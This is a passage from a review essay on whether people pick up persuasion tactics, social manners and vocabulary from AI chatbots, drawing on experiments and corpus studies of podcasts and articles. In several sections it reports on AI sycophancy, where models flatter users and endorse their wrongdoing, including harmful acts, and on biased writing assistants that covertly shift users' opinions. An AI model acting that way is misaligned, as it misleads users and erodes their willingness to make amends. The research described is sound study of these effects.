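The most direct test of whether people can learn persuasion from an AI comes from the same set of experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue in text chats for policies the debaters had chosen. The debaters had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 6.0 points more than they did.

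The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they argued for the same policies again, without the AI and with copying and pasting disabled.

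The debaters changed how they argued. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54% rise. But they moved opinions by only 1.0 point more than before (95% confidence interval: 0.5 less to 2.5 more), which could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't show that the extra claims were useless. In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's. That cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and made it 4.2 points less persuasive. If equal percentage changes in the number of claims have equal effects, a 54% rise should be worth roughly

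4.2 × ln(1.54) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.6 points.

The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. The debaters may therefore have learned a tactic that works but could use it only on a small scale.

The slowed-down AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, although the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The debaters must have been doing something else well, so they may have had little to learn from the AI apart from using more facts. People with no training in argument might have more to learn. Random members of the public moved opinions by only 4.7 points, but the researchers did not coach them.

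The experiment also had no group of debaters who spent another eight hours preparing without the AI. Debaters who had read more about the same ten policies might also have made more claims. Nobody tested whether the coached debaters could pass their new habits on to teammates.

### Practice in writing, debate and conflict

Other studies test whether people keep related skills, with mixed results. In *Learning from examples*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones without it. They suggest that AI can help people learn by giving them good examples suited to the task. A cover letter is an attempt to persuade, so this is some evidence that people can learn persuasive writing from AI. But the study covered only one familiar kind of document, and the writers did not have to answer objections.

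In *Moving Beyond Review* (2026), students wrote deeper and better-organised reflections while using a supportive writing tool, but the gains did not reliably carry over to a later test without it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of AI tutors by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), found that few studies test whether students can apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later.

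People can also accept an AI's reasoning without learning to reason that way themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged whether news items were true, and talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21 percentage points. They also judged new items alone right after using the AI. By the fourth week, their accuracy on these items had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they missed more fake ones. They may have stopped checking suspicious claims.

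Research on AI debate coaching has not yet shown whether people pick up persuasion tactics from AI. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared arguments by people and by GPT to see how AI might help students prepare, but did not test whether students debated better after studying them. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to help people practise handling conflicts. It teaches them when to use cooperative strategies and when to appeal to rules or make threats. These tactics also came from people, since the system takes them from an existing framework for conflict training.

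### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People might also absorb an AI's way of arguing while it helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, always in favour of one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards its view.

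In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift among 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and felons' voting rights (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The AI's suggestions changed opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did, even among writers who didn't accept them (PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

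*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on it. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

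These writers adopted some of the assistant's points as well as its opinions, and put them into their own words, but they did so while the assistant was still making suggestions. The experiments measured opinions afterwards and did not ask for a second essay without help, so they can't show whether writers kept a form of argument, such as answering an objection before making their own case. A researcher could test this by having the same people write about an unrelated issue a week later, without the assistant. An opinion about social media would be of little use in an essay on the death penalty, but a way of answering objections might reappear.

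### When people stop believing a familiar tactic

People may also learn to distrust arguments that sound like an AI's. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders but lost about one point with each question, while the human persuaders did not become less effective. Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After people had firmly stuck to a correct answer against Claude's advice, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

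This was probably a reaction to one unreliable partner. People didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the experiment did not test whether they would later distrust a person who argued in the same style. The researchers also suggest that people may resist rhetoric they recognise as a tactic. They found more repetitive rhetorical patterns in the AI's messages than in people's.

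To distrust AI-style argument in general, people would have to recognise it, which may be difficult even for sceptics. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found no consistent link between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to identify its writing. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

In job applications, however, readers stopped rewarding a persuasive feature of the writing even without knowing who had used AI. A good cover letter used to show that an applicant had read the job description carefully. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reported a field experiment in which software improved jobseekers' writing, and predicted that such tools would "ruin" writing as this kind of signal.

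Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. Before the tool arrived in April 2023, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back from employers. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%, although workers used the tool for only about one letter in six and employers couldn't see which ones.

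The correlation also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool. Some of these may have been written with ChatGPT, but the result suggests that a person who had learned to write tailored letters unaided would have lost much of the benefit too. Experienced employers changed their behaviour the most, and employers overall began to rely more on workers' past ratings. A newcomer with an excellent letter but no ratings would therefore have found it harder to compete.

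## Chatbot use and how people treat one another

Someone who talks every day to a chatbot that never tires, takes offence or asks for anything in return might come to find other people hard work. Earlier research looked at the opposite influence. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people treat computers as social actors, with much the same politeness, reciprocity and turn-taking they use with one another. Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), point out that this account covers only how people's habits with each other shape their dealings with machines. They suggest that people's habits with machines now also affect how they treat one another.

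### How "norm leakage" would work

Gu and colleagues use the term norm leakage for habits of communication that people form with AI and carry into how they talk to and judge other people. They think it happens roughly like this:

1. A person finds that a chatbot answers a curt command as well as a polite request, and stops bothering with "please" or an explanation.
2. The chatbot complies at once, and often agrees with the person or flatters them. It can't be offended, so they never have to apologise or smooth things over.
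3. With repetition, the curt style becomes a habit, and the person starts to expect a capable partner who rarely objects.
4. They bring the same style to people, judge them more harshly, or get frustrated when somebody resists.

Training could make models agree with users even more, because people tend to give agreeable answers high ratings and developers use those ratings to train them.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish. Gu and colleagues support it with research on behavioural spillover, such as the finding that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. People like to be consistent, and they infer their own attitudes from what they do, so someone who gives orders all day may conclude that she is a direct person. Spillover is more likely between settings that feel alike, and talking to a language model feels more like talking to a person than using older software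 did.

Habits from talking to a chatbot can carry over to people only if the chatbot seems enough like a person. But if people treat computers as social actors, they should also be more polite to a more humanlike chatbot. For norm leakage to occur, people must therefore be ruder to a chatbot than to a colleague while still experiencing the two conversations as similar.

An experiment by Tey and others suggests that talking to an AI can affect how people treat someone else afterwards. Gu and colleagues describe it as among the clearest evidence of this. All the participants chatted with GPT-4, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person called Alex. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding and less cheerful, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the judgements followed a bell curve, a random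 person from the AI group would have been harsher than a random person from the Alex group about 57% of the time. But we can't tell from these two groups whether talking to an AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder. A third group who talked to nobody would help to settle that.

The other experiments that Gu and colleagues cite fit their mechanism less well. In one, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish a stranger's wrongdoing. In others, bots that refused to cooperate made people less cooperative with humans later. These experiments show carryover from selfish or unfair machines, whereas norm leakage is supposed to come from machines that are too obliging.

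Gu and colleagues present norm leakage as a hypothesis and write that most of the evidence concerns effects measured shortly after a single session. Nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. Messaging apps had made people briefer and more direct before chatbots became common, so a change in manners over the past few years could have other causes.

### Flattering advice and the willingness to apologise

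Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its users or flatter them more than they deserve, plays a large part in this argument. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and what it does to people who are in a dispute. They gave 11 language models three kinds of material and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

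- 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 points higher.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of them.

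Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans do. The figure seems to be an average of the three results above, which would make it a gap of 49 percentage points, larger than a 49% relative increase. On ordinary requests for advice, it would mean the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The models included GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced, so current chatbots may affirm users more or less often.

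The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved.

People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the imagined disputes, willingness to make amends fell by 1.0 and 1.3 points, so imagined disputes exaggerate the effect on people with a real relationship at stake. The flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view,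 which may explain the effect.

These ratings measure what people intended to do, and they were collected immediately after one interaction. The study did not check whether participants later called the friend or relative they had fallen out with. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to that person. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of people who used the critical AI apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who used the flattering one. Writing an apology for a researcher is easier than apologising to someone who is angry.

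Flattery may also not explain the whole difference between the groups. These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so part of the difference could come from critical replies making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict, and those with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more or become worse at seeing the other side. These participants answered different questions from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so both results can be right, but the comparison suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the criticism.

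In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that the reply came from a person. This made no difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A flattering friend would presumably do as much damage as a flattering chatbot, but most people have few friends who are available at any hour and take their side so reliably.

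Flattering advice from a chatbot may make people less willing to apologise in the dispute they asked about, but this would be norm leakage only if they also became less apologetic in general. A researcher could test for leakage by having people discuss one quarrel with a flattering chatbot for several days, then observing how they handle an unrelated disagreement with a stranger.

### A made-up word that children used with their parents

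A small study of children gives more direct evidence that people can pick up a way of speaking from an agent and use it with a person. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) had 22 children aged five to ten talk to an animated character on a tablet. The character told them that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that they could say "bungo" to remind it to speed up. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without being reminded.

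The researchers invented the word so that children could not have heard it anywhere else. They then had other speakers slow down in the same way, without mentioning the word:

| Who was speaking slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 |
| A researcher the child had just met | 4 of 22 |

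Children said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, but most made a joke of it with their parents. One girl beamed and told her mother "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it, and several parents said it had become a private joke at home. When the researcher dragged out her question, most children waited politely and then answered it, although many had used the word with a parent only minutes before.

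The children used the word when the character was gone, so this is carryover to people, though a very mild case. The home test took place within about a day and relied on parents' reports. The parents knew about the experiment and sped up when they heard the word, which gave children a reason to keep saying it. The children believed they were learning from a machine, but a hidden researcher was choosing the character's words, so it wasn't an AI agent in the strict sense.

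The study also tested explicit teaching: the character taught children "bungo" and reminded those who forgot it. Many parents worry instead about habits that nobody sets out to teach, such as barking orders at Alexa, which a child may not even notice. Alexis Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that the team was curious about such habits, which children pick up in conversation through everyday contact with voice assistants.

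One parent's story shows how far the word was from spreading. The day after the session, a mother began speaking more slowly while talking with her daughter and husband. The girl shouted the word and laughed because her father didn't understand. He had heard it from someone who learned it from the character, which is how the word would begin to spread between people, but she was enjoying that he didn't know what it meant.

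### Five days of advice from a chatbot

People usually use chatbots for months, so hour-long experiments can miss effects that build up gradually. Three recent experiments lasted between five days and four weeks. The five-day experiment addressed norms most directly.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the model. The first had no information about the person, the second received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

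By the end of the study, participants agreed more strongly that it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Average agreement rose by 0.17 points for advice, 0.45 for care and 0.47 for friendship. It rose most, by 0.74 points, for sharing intimate information with an AI.

People who used a personalised chatbot ended up less accepting of seeking advice than people who used the impersonal version. Acceptance was 0.22 points lower among those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations and 0.15 points lower among those whose chatbot had a profile. If the three groups were about the same size and started out alike, acceptance rose by roughly 0.29 points with the impersonal chatbot, 0.07 with the one that remembered and 0.14 with the one that had a profile. The chatbot with a memory also led to less acceptance of seeking care, but neither kind of personalisation had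 a detectable effect on acceptance of friendship or intimate information. The researchers made eight such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and only the effect of memory on advice would remain statistically significant after a strict correction.

Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the general rise in acceptance has no comparison group. The rise may well be real, because people often become more comfortable with things they have tried. But participants also spent a week answering questions about chatbots and advice, and could probably guess what interested the researchers.

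More importantly, these norms are about chatbots and do not necessarily affect how people treat each other. Participants also reported only what they themselves found acceptable, not what they thought other people would approve of.

A norm about chatbots could change what people expect of each other. If it becomes normal to take small worries to a chatbot first, a friend who rings late at night about a difficult email might seem inconsiderate, even though the same call would have been fine a few years earlier. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people how they think their friends would react to such a call.

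Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt asking different people for advice, which was the study's closest measure of how people treat one another. After five days, participants who used the impersonal chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than at the start. Those whose chatbot had a profile of them from a questionnaire showed no such decline. The researchers suggest that a chatbot using a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

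The daily topics might also have discouraged people from asking friends for help. One session asked participants to think about a relationship that drained their energy. If another group had written about the same topics in a diary over the same five days, the researchers could have seen how much of the fall was due to the chatbot.

### Three and four weeks of conversation

In the longest of the three experiments, Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They measured how lonely people were, how much they socialised, and whether they became emotionally dependent on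 the chatbot or used it excessively.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues write that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they were and how much they socialised at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might have seen fewer friends and also spent more time with the chatbot, without either causing the other.

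Participants also had little contact with the chatbot, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who use a chatbot for two and a half hours in an evening.

Of the three, only the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues included people without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times in three weeks. The topics often involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody, so that flattery would make a difference.

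People with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others and did not feel less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points for those with the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a machine makes people feel understood with so little effort, ordinary conversation starts to look worse.

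In a separate experiment with 592 people, they had found a similar effect after a single conversation. People who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough.

This is the best evidence so far that weeks with an agreeable chatbot can affect how people feel about each other, but the difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to treat that measure as exploratory. The difference is also between users of two chatbots. People who weren't given a chatbot filled in surveys only at the beginning and end, so the comparison doesn't show whether people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied than they would have been without one. Those not given a chatbot could presumably also still use ChatGPT at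 home.

The experiment also did not record how participants behaved towards anyone. A woman who finds her sister less understanding than a chatbot may snap at her, or she may hide her disappointment and be as kind as ever, in which case her sister would notice no change. Feeling a little less satisfied is at most an early sign that norms between people are changing.

### Separate manners for machines and people

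The contrary view to norm leakage is that people learn different manners for different partners and will do the same with chatbots. For example, many people who shout at a printer are civil to the person who comes to fix it.

Children can adjust their speech to the listener from an early age. Hiniker and colleagues review research showing that two-year-olds explain themselves differently to a stranger than to a parent, and that very young bilingual children switch languages to suit the listener. Older children phrase requests more softly to people of high status than to people of low status. Children also understand early that computers and robots are a different kind of thing from people. The "bungo" experiment fits this pattern, because most children who played with the word at home or with a parent did not try it on a stranger.

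Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, offer a theory of how people keep these manners separate. They argue that what counts as proper depends on the relationship. A boss may give orders to an employee, but an employee may not give orders to a boss, and friends are supposed to care for each other without keeping track of who owes what. People apply these rules to an AI according to the role it plays. An AI maths tutor that refuses to discuss a student's loneliness may seem professional, but a mental health app that did the same would seem faulty.

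If this is right, someone who gives a chatbot curt orders may be following the rules for dealing with an assistant, and has no reason to use them with her husband. But the theory also suggests that habits would be most likely to carry over to people whose role resembles the chatbot's. She might become curt with a human assistant or a waiter, and someone with an always patient AI companion might grow impatient with a partner. Earp and colleagues also warn that social AI could foster unrealistic expectations of human relationships. Researchers who looked only at how chatbot users treat strangers, or only at how they treat their families, could miss such an effect.

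People may also practise good habits with a machine. Hiniker and colleagues cite several studies in which autistic people worked with conversational agents or social robots designed to teach social skills. In one, people who trained with an agent handled conversations more skilfully than those who had not. In another, autistic children who interacted with a robot went on to speak and interact more with other people. These cases of helpful carryover count against the idea that time with machines must make people worse at dealing with one another. But general-purpose chatbots are not designed to teach those skills.

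An ordinary chatbot can encourage people to connect with others. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify ChatGPT's replies and found that, in text conversations, about 23% reminded users of the value of human connection and about 15% suggested doing something with other people. Users who saw more empathy in the chatbot socialised slightly more by the end of the month-long study, although sociable people may be quicker to see empathy.

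Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may practise patience or empathy with AI, and that blunt habits may stay confined to chatbots, especially where close relationships are involved. They want developers to build chatbots that stay courteous without flattering users and respond calmly but firmly to abuse. It is uncertain whether such chatbots would make users kinder to other people, just as it is uncertain whether obliging ones make them ruder. If people keep separate manners for machines, neither design would much affect how they treat one another.

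## Records of speech and writing since ChatGPT

Most research on manners relies on surveys or on a few minutes of behaviour, but vocabulary leaves a far larger record. People publish millions of dated documents and recordings every year, and computers can count the words in them. Chatbots use some words much more often than people do, so if people start using those words more just after a chatbot's release, they may have picked them up from it.

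"Delve" is the best-known example. To measure how much more a model uses a word than people do, researchers ask it to polish texts that people wrote. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared the odds that a scientific abstract contained each word before and after a model edited it. In one large collection, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold. If 0.1% of abstracts had contained the word before editing, about 28% would have contained it afterwards.

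People had used "delve" for centuries, and ChatGPT only made them encounter it more often, so the word isn't an AI-originated tactic. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire preferences for words like this when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers.

### Why speech is better evidence than writing

For *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025.

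A language model may have written some of the sentences in these records, or translated them from the author's own language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives an estimate that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) warns that detecting AI's traces in text doesn't show that human language has changed.

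Yakura and colleagues began with 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Speakers often prepare such talks in writing, whereas people talking freely have to find each word in their own vocabulary, so the researchers also collected 771,591 podcast episodes. For a larger podcast collection, running to April 2026, they tried to keep only unscripted conversation. Three people rated 399 episodes by how often the speakers hesitated, repeated themselves or corrected a word, and the researchers trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on episodes not used in training, and filtering with it left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

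### Building a comparison word

Counting "delve" before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 isn't enough, because all words rise and fall in popularity. Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison out of other words with a similar past. Suppose a chatbot favours "glean" and has no preference about "ladder" or "velvet". These invented figures show how many podcast episodes in every 1,000 contain each word:

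| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ladder" | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| "Velvet" | 30 | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Mixture: 75% "ladder", 25% "velvet" | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| "Glean" | 15 | 16 | 17 | 28 |

The mixture matches "glean" exactly until the chatbot's release at the end of 2022, although neither word resembles it alone. The mixture predicts that "glean" would have reached 20 episodes per 1,000 by 2024 without the chatbot. The actual figure is 28, which is 40% higher. Comparing 2024 with 2022 would have given an increase of 65%, but that includes a rise that was already under way.

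For each real word, the researchers built the mixture from 100 candidates with similar histories over the previous six years. They left out words that ChatGPT overuses or underuses. They also left out the 20 words closest in meaning to the real word, because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They then ran the same procedure on each of the 100 candidates for "delve", as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None departed from its prediction as sharply as "delve" did.

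### Which words rose in speech

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control predicted (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). The rise was about 31% in business podcasts and 32% in education podcasts, though the education figure could be due to chance. It was 9% in a sample of all kinds of podcasts, and the word became slightly rarer in sports podcasts. This is roughly what one would expect if the word spread from people who read a lot of AI-edited text.

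Yakura and colleagues also examined the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most among the 3,535 they could track. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of these rose and eight fell, although only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were clear. The typical word peaked about 50% above its synthetic control. The lasting change was probably smaller, because a peak is the highest point in a fluctuating series.

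Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied far less speech but compared the same shows over time. Their 22.1 million words came from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that had become much more common in writing, 20 appeared in the podcasts, where 14 became more common and six became less common. Together, the 20 words became about 23% more common. Their synonyms became about 3% more common, which could be chance. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency. "Align" rose by 37%, but perhaps only because more guests were discussing how to align AI with human values.

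Many of the words that have become common in articles have barely changed in speech, or have become rarer. The table combines Thelwall and Kousha's figures for articles with those of Anderson and colleagues for podcasts:

| Word | Articles containing it, 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Uses per million spoken words, before 2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
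| Meticulous | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Pivotal | 5.2% | 17.9% | 18.0% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Crucial | 29.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Groundbreaking | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the change was clearly larger in writing than in speech. By 2024, "delve" was about ten times as common in articles as in 2021. In the podcasts it rose by 47%, close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found, but the counts only went from about 30 to about 50, too few to rule out chance. Of the six words in the table, only "crucial" changed clearly in speech, and it fell. "Underscore" rose more than any other word family in the articles that Thelwall and Kousha studied, but fell in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied. Most of the change in writing therefore probably comes from text that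 models wrote or edited.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares writing and speech within one profession. The researchers counted eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant" and "enhance", in more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. The words' combined frequency rose in both, but less in the talks. Machine learning researchers were among the heaviest early users of language models, so other professions may have changed less. Geng, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers may have prepared their talks or slides with a model.

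### Other explanations for the rise

A speaker who prepared with a chatbot may repeat its words without having made them a habit. Screening out scripted podcasts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the classifier detects hesitation, and a host who has just read a chatbot's summary of a guest's book can hesitate as much as anyone.

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which may only have amplified an existing fashion. They had no way to estimate what would have happened without it. Synthetic control accounts for steady trends, but a fashion could have sped up in late 2022 by coincidence. Yakura and colleagues checked this by treating each of 28 earlier months as if it were ChatGPT's release date. On average, use of the words typical of ChatGPT accelerated after the real release but not after any of the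 false dates.

Podcast vocabulary could also change because different people are recording. Yakura and colleagues found nearly the same rise in "delve" after removing the shows that used it most, so a few shows weren't responsible. Anderson and colleagues used the same shows throughout to avoid this problem, but Lex Fridman's interviews still grew from about 21% of the words in their sample before 2022 to 31% afterwards, because his episodes got longer. Guests also change, and a shift towards more technical ones would explain why words like "python" and "vector" became more common, but it is a poor explanation for "boast".

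People may have picked up the words without using AI, which is the hardest possibility to exclude. A podcaster who has never used ChatGPT could read "delve" in a paper that ChatGPT edited, or hear it from a colleague. The word would have come from AI in both cases, but only the second could be person-to-person transmission, and only if the colleague had learned the word and wasn't reading it aloud. The recordings don't show which speakers used chatbots, so researchers can't use them to separate these routes. Anderson and colleagues think researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years, recording both their use of AI and the AI-written text they read.

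### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot in an experiment with 496 participants. Each person played 12 rounds of a guessing game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures in writing. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" over "cup" or "repair" over "fix", and randomly varied the preferred words across participants. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

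This is good evidence of carryover, but only over a very short period. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people already preferred those words. However, participants were describing the new pictures for an imaginary future player of the same game, so they had reason to keep using words that had just worked. Someone who says "mug" in that situation might go back to "cup" afterwards. The experiment shows how a chatbot could lead people to adopt a word, and the podcasts suggest that some words last much longer than three minutes. Neither study followed the same person from a chatbot to a conversation with a friend.

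### Words that faded and words that lasted

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024. In the six months to April 2026, it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample of all podcasts. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

People may have dropped "delve" because it had become known as a sign of AI writing, or because newer models stopped using it. The decline began at about the time OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o, which still raised the odds of "delve" about 40-fold when it edited abstracts, so people were still seeing the word unusually often when they began to drop it. GPT-5 later used it less than human authors do, and people who copied GPT-5 might have said it less too. But Yakura and colleagues found no decline in the spoken use of words that ChatGPT avoided during the first 18 months after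 its release. Deliberate avoidance is therefore the likelier reason for a fall in "delve" below its level before ChatGPT, although nobody has asked speakers why they use it less.

Of the 80 terms that Thelwall and Kousha tracked in articles, 30 became less common in 2025, including "delve" and "intricate". Others continued to rise, such as "underscoring", which went from 8.3% of articles to 17.2% in a year. It isn't possible to tell from the articles whether authors had begun to delete the declining words or their software had stopped producing them, since either change would make the words less common.

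The influence may since have moved to whole phrases, which are harder to count. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) reports that professionals have noticed chatbot-style compliments and prompt-like commands in their conversations. The commands would fit the idea that people who are curt with chatbots become curt with colleagues, but these are anecdotes from people who already suspect that AI has changed them. A researcher could apply synthetic control to phrases if current models overuse some of them as distinctively as early models overused "delve". That may be difficult, because GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the original words and people now talk to many models.

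### Writing that becomes more alike

AI could also make people's writing more uniform without making any one word popular. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and others, which found that language models keep the main content intact but make texts simpler and more alike. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that signs of an author's native language have become fainter in research abstracts since language models arrived. Those signs faded much further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts, so authors evidently still keep much of their own style.

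*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Participants wrote essays about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. For some of them, GPT-4o suggested how to continue as they typed, and it often suggested pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays by people from the same country were also more alike with AI.

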